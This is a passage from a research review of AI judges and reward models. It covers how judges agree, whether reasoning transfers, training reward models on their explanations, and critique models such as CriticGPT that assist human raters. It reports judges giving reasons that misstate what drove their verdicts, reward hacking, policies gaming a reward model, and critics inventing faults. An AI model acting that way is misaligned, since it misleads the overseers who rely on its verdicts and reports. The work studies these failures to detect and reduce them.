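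Agreement on the order of factors gives more information about how much weight the models put on each one. Among the factors that both models named, this agreement averaged 0.873 for advisors and 0.776 for risk. The paper doesn't define this measure either, but chance would give 0.5 if it is the share of pairs in the same order and 0 if it is a rank correlation. Both averages are above chance in either case, so the models tended to rank their shared factors alike, even in the risk task.

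Two models can name the same factor but give different reasons. Both could cite a client's age and recommend different advisors. Two judges could both cite accuracy, one because it marked A's boiling point as correct and the other because it marked B's as correct. A useful comparison has to include which answer the factor favoured and why.

Models can also agree on the wrong factor. The models cited jailbreak attempts more often than risks that had a greater effect on the scores, and comparing their lists with one another would not have revealed this.

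### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested transfer as follows:

1. One model solves a problem and writes a chain of thought.
2. A separate model, o4-mini, deletes the sentences that state the answer.
3. The researchers insert the remaining text into another model's thinking section, in place of its own reasoning, and that model gives an answer.
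4. They repeat this with several models and measure how often pairs of models give the same answer.

They used five open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. Of the 200 problems, 100 came from MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. The other 100 were instruction-induction problems, where a model sees five input-output pairs and has to state the rule that connects each input to its output.

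Sharing a chain of thought raised consistency between models from 25% to 66% on the medical calculations and from 54% to 62% on the rule-finding problems. The rule-finding figures measure how similar the models' written rules were rather than how often they matched exactly, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The shared reasoning clearly influenced the answers. When each model wrote new reasoning for the medical problems, its answers matched across runs only 20% to about 50% of the time, less often than different models' answers matched when they shared the same reasoning. But a calculation with its final answer deleted can still contain the formula and all the values, so that the second model only has to do the arithmetic. Hidden-verdict tests have a similar leakage problem.

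The models also agreed on wrong answers. No form of shared reasoning raised average accuracy on the medical problems above about 42%, so pairs of models can't have agreed on the right answer more often than that. At 66% consistency, they must have given the same wrong answer in at least 24 of every 100 comparisons.

Reasoning from a weak model could lower a strong model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical problems right with no reasoning text, but only 24% when given the small Nemotron model's reasoning. Nemotron's own accuracy rose from 10% with no reasoning to 34% with QwQ's. An explanation that transfers well between models can therefore spread an error as easily as a correct method.

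Pal and colleagues also built explanations from several models, one sentence at a time. Two "generator" models proposed continuations of up to 15 tokens, and an "evaluator" model selected the more predictable one, based on its own probabilities. The selected text was added to the explanation, and the process repeated until a generator ended its reasoning or the explanation reached a length limit. On the medical problems, the most consistent combinations used GPT-OSS as the evaluator. Accuracy with these combined explanations was about 38% to 40%, hardly better than the 37% to 39% from sharing the reasoning of one of the three larger models. Selecting text for its predictability may explain why the method improved agreement more than accuracy.

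Training can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the medical problems with reinforcement learning. When the five other models read its reasoning, their consistency rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.30. Training a small Llama model in the same way improved both.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated explanations of ten medical problems for clarity, ease of following and confidence that they had understood the reasoning, and ranked them by how understandable they were. Explanations that produced more consistency between models received better ratings, and the ratings were more strongly related to consistency than to accuracy. However, this finding is based on only four ways of producing explanations. Many participants also lacked the medical knowledge to use the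 explanations to solve a problem, so the study measured whether the reasoning seemed clear, which is closer to plausibility than to correctness.

All of these experiments concern problem solving, not preference judging. To adapt the test, a researcher could take one judge's explanation for choosing Answer A, remove the verdict, and give the rest to a second judge along with the question and both answers. The researcher would compare the second judge's verdicts with and without the explanation, then repeat the test with an equally fluent explanation for Answer B as a control. If the second judge follows whichever explanation it receives, its agreement with the first judge shows only that it is easy to persuade.

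### Models favour their own explanations

A model may also be more likely to accept another model's reasons when they resemble its own. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) had six models explain why a scenario showed social bias. One scenario described two people at a community meeting and assumed, without evidence, that one of them spoke at almost every meeting. Each model then read the explanations, including its own, and judged whether each was convincing.

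For each reading model, Liu and Chu ranked the six explainers by how often the reader agreed with them. Averaged over four datasets, every model's explanations ranked higher when that model was the reader than when the other models were. This comparison helps separate self-preference from quality, because a model that wrote better explanations should rank highly with every reader. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

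The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B, which did not favour its own explanations on two of the datasets, and DeepSeek-V3, which did not on the other two. Ranks also do not show the size of a difference, since agreement rates of 95% and 94% produce the same ranking as 95% and 60%. Liu and Chu found no significant overall difference in how convincing the six models' explanations were, so some changes in rank may reflect small differences.

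The task was not preference judging, and all the explanations argued for the same conclusion. Still, the result is grounds for caution when using one model to check whether another has given a good reason. Closely related or identical models may agree partly because they favor the same kinds of explanations.

### The argument from agreement

People often treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is reliable. Written out, the argument is:

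1. Several judges give the same reason for the same verdict.
2. They arrive at that reason independently.
3. Independent judges would be unlikely to give the same reason unless it had produced their verdicts.
4. Therefore the reason produced their verdicts.

A tester can check the first premise, but the result depends on how strictly they match reasons. "Clearer" and "easier to follow" probably count as the same reason, but "clearer" and "better organised" may not.

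Different judges are often not independent. Many learned from similar text, and some come from the same family of models. Liu and Chu found that Qwen2.5 models made similar judgments about social bias, as did the two DeepSeek models, although the Llama 3.1 models agreed with each other less. Judges can also take their reasons from the prompt, so if every judge is told to consider depth and level of detail, many explanations will mention them. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, instead of assuming that a panel's judges are independent.

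Even when two judges are independent, their explanations of their own verdicts don't support each other the way two witnesses' descriptions of the same car do, because each judge is describing a separate computation. If one judge chose answer A because of the boiling point it gave, the other may have chosen it for a different reason. Repeated runs of one judge do describe the same model, but they aren't independent, so a judge that misdescribes itself once may do so every time.

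Suppose two judges pick the longer answer in all 100 comparisons because of its length, but both explain every verdict by saying that the answer is clearer. None of the 200 explanations is faithful, yet the judges agree on every verdict and reason, and they give the same reasons when a tester runs them again. The explanations would probably transfer too, because a third model that reads "the explanation of cooking times is clearer" can tell which answer to choose.

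Adding a third judge that also prefers longer answers would make the explanations look better supported without making any of them more accurate. As with a single judge, this preference would be revealed only by comparisons where the longer answer is worse.

How much agreement should raise our confidence depends on how often unfaithful explanations also agree. Suppose half of a judge's explanations are faithful, and a second judge gives the same reason for 80% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones. Among the explanations that the second judge repeats, the share that is faithful is

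$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.53$$

Agreement has raised the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 53%. If the second judge had repeated only 10% of the unfaithful explanations, agreement would have raised it to 89%. Overlap scores don't distinguish these cases because they don't show which explanations were faithful.

### Faithful judges that disagree

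Two judges can give different reasons for choosing the same answer, and both explanations can be faithful. Suppose a developer instructs one judge to assess scientific accuracy and another to assess practical usefulness. Both choose Answer A to the pasta question, the first because of what it says about the boiling point and the second because of its cooking tip.

The developer then edits the answers. Exchanging the two statements about the boiling point changes the accuracy judge's verdict but not the usefulness judge's. Moving the cooking tip from Answer A to Answer B does the reverse. Each judge responds to the reason it gave, so both explanations are well supported. With the tip in Answer B, the judges reach opposite verdicts, and each can still explain its own faithfully.

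The developer can use such disagreement to see that the answers have different strengths. If the developer rewarded the judges for giving matching reasons, the usefulness judge might learn to cite the boiling point while still choosing based on the tip. The judges' reasons would then overlap more, but the usefulness judge's explanation would become unfaithful.

### What agreement does show

Agreement is better evidence about the answers than about the judges. "Answer B gets the boiling point wrong" is a claim that two judges can both check, so here the comparison with witnesses works. If each judge makes a false claim of this kind with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both make it is

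$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If two judges each have an error rate of 10%, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge adds nothing. A developer who wants a second opinion on a fact is therefore better off with a judge whose past errors differ from the first judge's, even if it is slightly less accurate.

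Repeatability has a more limited use. If a judge gives the same reasons in 20 runs, a developer can study one explanation knowing that another run would probably produce a similar one. Repeatability also makes it easier to interpret the effect of editing an answer. If a judge cites the incorrect boiling point in every run on the original answers and stops citing it once the error is removed, the change is unlikely to be random variation. The developer can then check whether the verdict changed as well.

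## Training reward models on their explanations

Developers train most generative reward models on verdicts alone. In this outcome-only training, the model makes several attempts at the same comparison, each containing an explanation and a verdict. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. That text includes the explanation, so the explanation also becomes more or less likely based on the verdict's reward.

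Suppose a reward model makes four attempts at the pasta comparison, where people preferred Answer A:

| Attempt | Reward for the verdict | Minus the average | Reward for verdict and reasons | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A, cites the boiling point | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Picks A, cites its friendly tone | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Picks A, claims that B has spelling mistakes | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
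| Picks B, calls it more detailed | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

Outcome-only training makes the invented spelling mistakes as much more likely as the correct point about boiling.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that this problem is worse for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a model rarely reaches the right number in a long calculation by accident. The researchers compared the models' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems.

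### Better verdicts, worse reasons

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with outcome-only rewards, then trained them again from the same starting point with a reward that also depends on reasons. They report these effects on explanations:

| | Before training | Outcome-only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
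| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The drop is modest on HelpSteer3 but about 30% of the original score on creative writing. During training, the two kinds of reward model picked the right answer about equally often, so a developer watching only accuracy would have noticed no difference. The outcome-only model cited less specific evidence and made more general remarks, such as that one response was more detailed.

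The rise in one-sided praise is the clearest sign of damage, because the outcome-only reward neither encouraged nor discouraged praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner and then praises it, which is possible, but a change in the text doesn't show when the model decided. The near disappearance of praise under the other reward is less impressive, because the human lists contain mostly faults and a model rewarded for matching them gains little reward from praise.

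Lai and colleagues found a similar decline with Qwen3-14B. Outcome-only training raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In 1,000 comparisons, that means 14 more correct verdicts but 44 fewer that are both correct and acceptably explained. Spurious correctness also rose by about 9 points on each of their other two datasets.

Spurious correctness hardly changed for the smaller Qwen3-8B, falling from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rising by 1 to 2 points on the other datasets. Outcome-only training can therefore make explanations worse, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

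### Two ways to reward reasons

Lai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward. A checker compares the explanation with a reference, and the reward model earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and the explanation passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last two columns of the pasta table follow this rule, which treats a correct verdict with a poor explanation as a wrong verdict. This is harsh on a judge that gives a valid reason missing from the reference.

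Wang and colleagues give partial credit. Their reward model lists its reasons in order of importance, and a checker matches them with the human list. The reward is

$$R = \text{AP} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad \text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

AP is average precision, a measure from search engine research. Here $n$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

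Take the three human reasons for rejecting Answer B: it has the boiling point wrong, gives no advice on cooking time, and explains the pot instead of the pasta. A judge picks A and lists four reasons:

| Position | Judge's reason | Match? | $P@k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has the boiling point wrong | Yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | A is friendlier | No | – |
| 3 | B doesn't advise a longer cooking time | Yes | 2/3 |
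| 4 | B is wordy | No | – |

The average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.56. If the judge had put the two unmatched reasons first, it would have been (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or about 0.28. If the judge had picked B, it would have scored zero in either case.

Under this formula, unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, and a lucky match there still raises it a little. If the judge's eighth reason happened to match the remaining human one, the score would rise from 0.56 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues limit the length of the list when they test judges but not when they train them, so training may encourage long lists of guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rejected recall, which has a similar weakness, because it tended to cause reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The paper uses an F1 score instead, which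 also accounts for how many of the judge's own points match.

### When reasons earn a reward without the verdict

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They give no figures, but the result makes sense because the reward no longer depended on the verdict. It is also relevant to the argument from order, because the model wrote its reasons before its verdict, yet learning to write better reasons didn't ensure that the verdict followed from them.

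*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested a milder version. Its normal reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict with a poor critique, and $1 + \lambda$ for a correct verdict with a good critique, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. When the researchers also rewarded critiques that came with wrong verdicts, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from a reported 0.648 to 0.628. But the seven scores printed for the normal version average 0.634, so the real loss was probably about 0.6 percentage points.

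Few preference datasets contain human critiques, so the same project trained a checker on the comparisons that have them, then used it to grade explanations for the rest. The checker became less accurate as the reward model's writing changed during training, so the researchers had to keep updating it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go further with a mixture of 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. One model learns to predict the key points that a good critique of a given pair should contain, and another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the explanation's score is

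$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A judge that matches one of three points scores 0.50 if it omits the other two and 0.33 if it misstates them. Unlike rationale consistency, this score penalises some false statements, but it does not penalise invented faults unrelated to the listed points. The score counts only when the verdict is correct. Li and colleagues report better accuracy than with outcome-only training on all seven of their benchmarks.

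When every attempt at a comparison reaches the wrong verdict, all the rewards are equal, so the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the correct verdict, and lets it try again.

Training on reasons also improved verdicts in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the models learned something from the reasons that they had not learned from the labels alone. On JudgeBench, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.1%, compared with 70.0% after outcome-only training, and their 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%.

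### Effects on the trained policy

In Lai and colleagues' set-up, the reward model compares the policy's answer with one that another model wrote in advance. The policy gets +1 if its answer wins and −1 if it doesn't. Since the policy never receives the explanation, rewarding the reward model for its reasons can help the policy only by improving the verdicts. A fixed benchmark may miss this improvement, because a judge that relies on bullet points makes more mistakes once the policy has learned to add them everywhere.

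Wang and colleagues tested policies on Arena Hard v2, which has separate sets of difficult prompts and creative-writing prompts. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1 before RLHF, 62.0 after training against the outcome-only reward model, and 69.1 after training against the one that also learned from reasons. On difficult prompts, the scores were 12.6, 19.1 and 21.2. The confidence intervals for the two trained policies are well separated on creative writing but overlap on difficult prompts.

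Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as the policy and tested it on eight benchmarks. In the table, "8B" and "14B" are the sizes of the reward model:

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | 8B, outcome-only | 8B, verdict and reasons | 14B, outcome-only | 14B, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
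| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (conversation) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (conversation) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

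Rewarding reasons raised the average score by 2.1 points with the 8B reward model and 2.3 points with the 14B model. However, the policy trained with the 8B model scored 3.4 points lower than its outcome-only counterpart on IFBench and 3.3 points lower on MultiChallenge. Its IFBench score was also 5.1 points lower than before RLHF. With the 14B model, rewarding reasons lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 0.7 points and made no difference on IFBench. All of that policy's improvement over its starting point came from the three conversation benchmarks, and its other five scores fell slightly.

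Outcome-only training may have made the 8B reward model less useful. When Lai and colleagues used the original Qwen3-8B as the reward model, the policy averaged 58.1, compared with 57.6 when they used the trained version. Training had raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The results table has no confidence intervals, so the half-point difference between the policies may be due to chance.

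AI judges also score some of the conversation benchmarks, which makes the gains there harder to interpret. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used four models to judge Arena-Hard answers from two policies, one trained against the paper's own reward model and the other against an outcome-only reward model. The first policy won 52.3% of comparisons on average and the second won 39.4%, with the rest tied. All four judges preferred the first policy, but its margin ranged from 5.5 points with Qwen3-Max to 23.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro. The first policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

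### Seven reward models behind a correlation

Lai and colleagues also trained two Qwen3-8B policies, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. These two reward models have similar accuracy but differ greatly in spurious correctness. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the benchmarks, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

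The policy in the second run was learning to get higher scores from RRM-32B without improving. RRM-32B's flawed explanations may have been a warning sign, but the two reward models also differ in size and training, so one pair of runs can't identify the cause.

Lai and colleagues then calculated how well different measures of a reward model predict the average score of the policy it trains. Accuracy correlated with policy scores at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the dataset. The share of comparisons where both the verdict and the explanation were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

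These figures appear to come from seven reward models: the original, outcome-only and reason-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, plus RRM-32B. The published tables give policy scores for all but RRM-32B. If its policy averaged about 54.8, the seven models reproduce five of the six published correlations. Leaving RRM-32B out changes the comparison considerably:

| Dataset | Accuracy, as published | Both right, as published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Both right, without RRM-32B |
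|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Among the other six reward models, accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well, though less well than the stricter measure does, so its apparent failure depends largely on one model. Even with all seven, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.99 for the HelpSteer3 correlation of 0.95, and about −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.37. These intervals assume seven independent cases, but six of the reward models come from two starting models, and Lai and colleagues trained two of the reward models to score well on the stricter measure.

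The controlled comparisons in the table of policy scores are better evidence because their reward models differ only in their training reward. They support a modest benefit from training on reasons, but not the claim that explanation quality almost determines policy quality.

### A checker for invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge for mathematical proofs. It describes any problems in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, the judge's reward depended on its format and on how close its score $s'$ was to a mathematician's score $s$:

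$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it skips a case. A judge that gives it 0.5 for an algebra mistake that isn't there still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this as a serious weakness because it lets the judge invent faults.

Their remedy was a checker that decides whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded the judge's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the checker to predict those grades. They then multiplied its grade into the judge's reward:

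$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The invented algebra mistake would now earn 0 if the checker caught it. After further training, the average grade for the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. Explanations can therefore improve without verdicts becoming more accurate. But the same checker supplied both the reward and the grades, and a model trained to satisfy a checker will usually score better with it. New grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

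The researchers used a similar reward for the model that writes the proofs, which also had to assess its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the proof was fatally flawed, the model received 0.24 when it reported the flaw accurately and nothing when it claimed the proof was perfect.

This checker needs no reference explanation because it can compare a claimed gap directly with the proof. Explanations of ordinary preferences are harder to check this way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the quality of 49 explanations from HelpSteer3. It was correct 73% of the time without human critiques and 92% of the time when it compared the explanations' main points with those in human critiques.

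### Explanations written to fit a known label

When no human reasons exist, developers often have a larger "teacher" model write them. The teacher may disagree with the human preference, so developers give it the correct label and have it explain why. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro this way for two of their test sets and most of their training data. Their reward model therefore learned from Gemini's explanations, and Gemini then graded the reward model's explanations against others that Gemini had written. Some of the reward model's lower spurious correctness may come from learning what Gemini tends to mention, though this objection does not apply to the policy scores.

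A student model trained on such explanations can also learn bad reasons from wrong labels. If someone mistakenly labels Answer B as better in the pasta comparison, the teacher might write that B is more direct, and the student would learn to value directness over correct physics.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, tried to filter out bad explanations of this kind. Their reward model assesses computer-generated images, using 80,000 human preferences without reasons. They trained it in three steps:

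1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives two images, the user's request and a hint stating which image people preferred. It compares the images on qualities such as accuracy and realism.
2. The same teacher receives the images and its explanation again, without the hint, and predicts the preference. The researchers keep the explanation only if the prediction matches the human label.
3. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the remaining explanations and verdicts without seeing the label.

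About 72% of explanations passed the filter, which mainly tests whether an explanation points to the right image, not whether its claims are true. Leakage is a particular concern because the explanation format includes a "winner" for each quality. If the researchers left those lines in, the teacher could copy the answer.

The teacher can also infer the preference from the images alone. On five sets of benchmark comparisons, it agreed with human preferences 64% to 76% of the time without an explanation. A pass rate of 72% is therefore hard to interpret unless the teacher also judges the same images with no explanation, as a control.

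The student benefited from the procedure as a whole, scoring 80.1% on an image-editing benchmark, compared with 62.8% for a student that learned from the teacher without the preference hints. However, the hints also gave the better student access to the human labels. Comparing it with a student trained on the labels without explanations, or with unfiltered explanations, would help isolate the benefit of the explanations.

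*JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal judgments, gives more direct evidence that the way a teacher writes its explanations matters. Its teacher also had access to the correct judgment, and with an unrestricted prompt it argued backwards from that judgment. The researchers then required it to reason forward from the case. Students trained on the forward explanations predicted criminal sentences better. When the researchers edited the facts of a case, these students also changed their output in the legally expected direction much more often. This is evidence that the facts affected their predictions in the right way, but it doesn't show that their written reasoning produced those predictions.

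### What these rewards leave untrained

Most of these rewards depend on whether an explanation agrees with a reference, and DeepSeekMath-V2's depends on whether it is correct about the proof. None depends on whether the explanation describes how the judge reached its verdict. "Faithful" has other meanings in this work. Shao and colleagues use it for analyses that report real faults, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for answers that agree with their source documents.

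Rewarding judges for matching human reasons can even favour unfaithful explanations. Suppose two judges always pick the longer answer. One has learned to list the kinds of fault that annotators mention, and the other writes "this answer is longer". When the longer answer is better, the first can earn the full reward, while the second earns nothing even though it gave its real reason.

A judge that based its verdict on those faults would do better than both, because it would also be right when the shorter answer was better. Training on reasons may therefore push judges towards using the reasons they write, if the training data contain enough such cases. The gains on JudgeBench are consistent with this, but also with a judge that had become better at detecting errors and still wrote its explanation separately. A developer could distinguish the two by running cue tests, and tests that remove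 a stated reason, on the same judge before and after training.

Researchers have begun to train language models directly to give faithful explanations, but the methods are still limited and not specific to judges. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a planted hint, and compares changes in the model's decision with changes in its explanation. It distinguishes this approach from FRODO, an earlier method that trains a model's answer to depend on its written reasoning. The paper reports that models trained on examples struggled to name influential factors that they had correctly identified, even when the prompt told them to explain their decisions.

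A developer could train a judge by swapping the date labels on two answers and rewarding its explanation for mentioning the date only when the swap changes the verdict. The judge could avoid the penalty by ignoring dates, which would be a good outcome, or by admitting that the date mattered. But a checker that compares explanations with human reasons would probably mark the admission wrong, because annotators who never saw the dates would not have mentioned them. A developer who combined the two rewards would have to exempt honest admissions from the comparison to avoid penalising them.

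## Explanations as an aid to human and automated checking

Explanations can also help people check answers that they couldn't grade unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program tests whether a file's path starts with those characters, and a reviewer who knows little about security might approve it. But a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the test, and a reviewer who reads this in a critique can confirm it by trying that path.

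Spelled out, the argument for using a judge's explanations this way is:

1. The explanation names a specific fault.
2. The reader can check that fault more easily than they can assess the whole answer.
3. The faults it names are enough to settle the verdict.
4. Therefore, by checking them, the reader can find out whether the verdict is right.

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help a reader check a program. If "/safedir2" gets through, the program is insecure, whatever made the judge reject it. But the reader can't tell from this fault why the judge rejected the program, because a judge that follows date labels could list the same fault.

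Many explanations don't satisfy the first premise, because a remark such as "more detailed" gives the reader nothing definite to check. Praise is also harder to check than criticism, because the reader can confirm an error by looking in one place but has to read the whole answer to confirm that it is accurate throughout. The third premise is especially doubtful in pairwise comparison, because a real fault in Answer B doesn't make Answer A better if A has a worse one.

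### Finding flaws with a model's help

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a language model's critiques helped labelers at OpenAI find flaws in summaries. Labelers received a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques by the model. On summaries the model had written itself, labelers working alone found a flaw 54% of the time and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the critiques, they found a flaw 78% of the time and the average rating fell to 4.9.

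The critiques might have lowered ratings by convincing labelers of flaws that weren't there, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the criticisms from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted labelers.

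The critiques helped labelers, and did not make them noticeably less careful. But labelers listed more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones probably also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary based on the published averages. Even with the critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to point out what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. One way used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used its written critiques: a person decided which criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem. The gap is

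$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{detect}} - Q_{\text{critique}}$$

where each $Q$ is the average quality of the answers chosen that way. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is right. If the model's estimates pick it 80 times in 100 and its critiques pick it 65 times, the gap is 15 points.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and 3-SAT logic puzzles, meaning that models were better at detecting bad answers than at pointing out their flaws. The gap was negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap for summaries showed no trend as models became more capable. The researchers suggest that a model might detect bad summaries partly from signs such as writing style, without finding a flaw it could report. The negative gaps may be partly due to the method, which lets a model guess at flaws without penalty because a person discards false criticisms.

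If a judge has a positive gap, its verdicts are more reliable than its stated reasons. Raters who overrule the judge whenever a stated fault is false will therefore overrule some correct verdicts. If they trust the verdict anyway, they are not using the explanation to check it.

### More faults found, more faults invented

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded the bugs, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

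CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT invented faults and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

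The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose one critique of three passages scores 2.0 and another of five passages scores 1.4. If $\lambda = 0.2$ is added for each passage, the totals are 2.6 and 2.4, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the totals are 3.2 and 3.4, and the longer one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data for RLHF, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each.

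Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments, so they could evidently check some of them. But they still reported more invented or trivial faults than contractors working alone, which means they failed to remove some of the faults CriticGPT had invented.

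The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of this difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

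Current models are far better at finding bugs, so these rates are out of date. The trade-off is likely to persist, because any critic can report more real faults by being less selective.

### Explanations that mislead raters

More recent experiments have compared explanations with other kinds of help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

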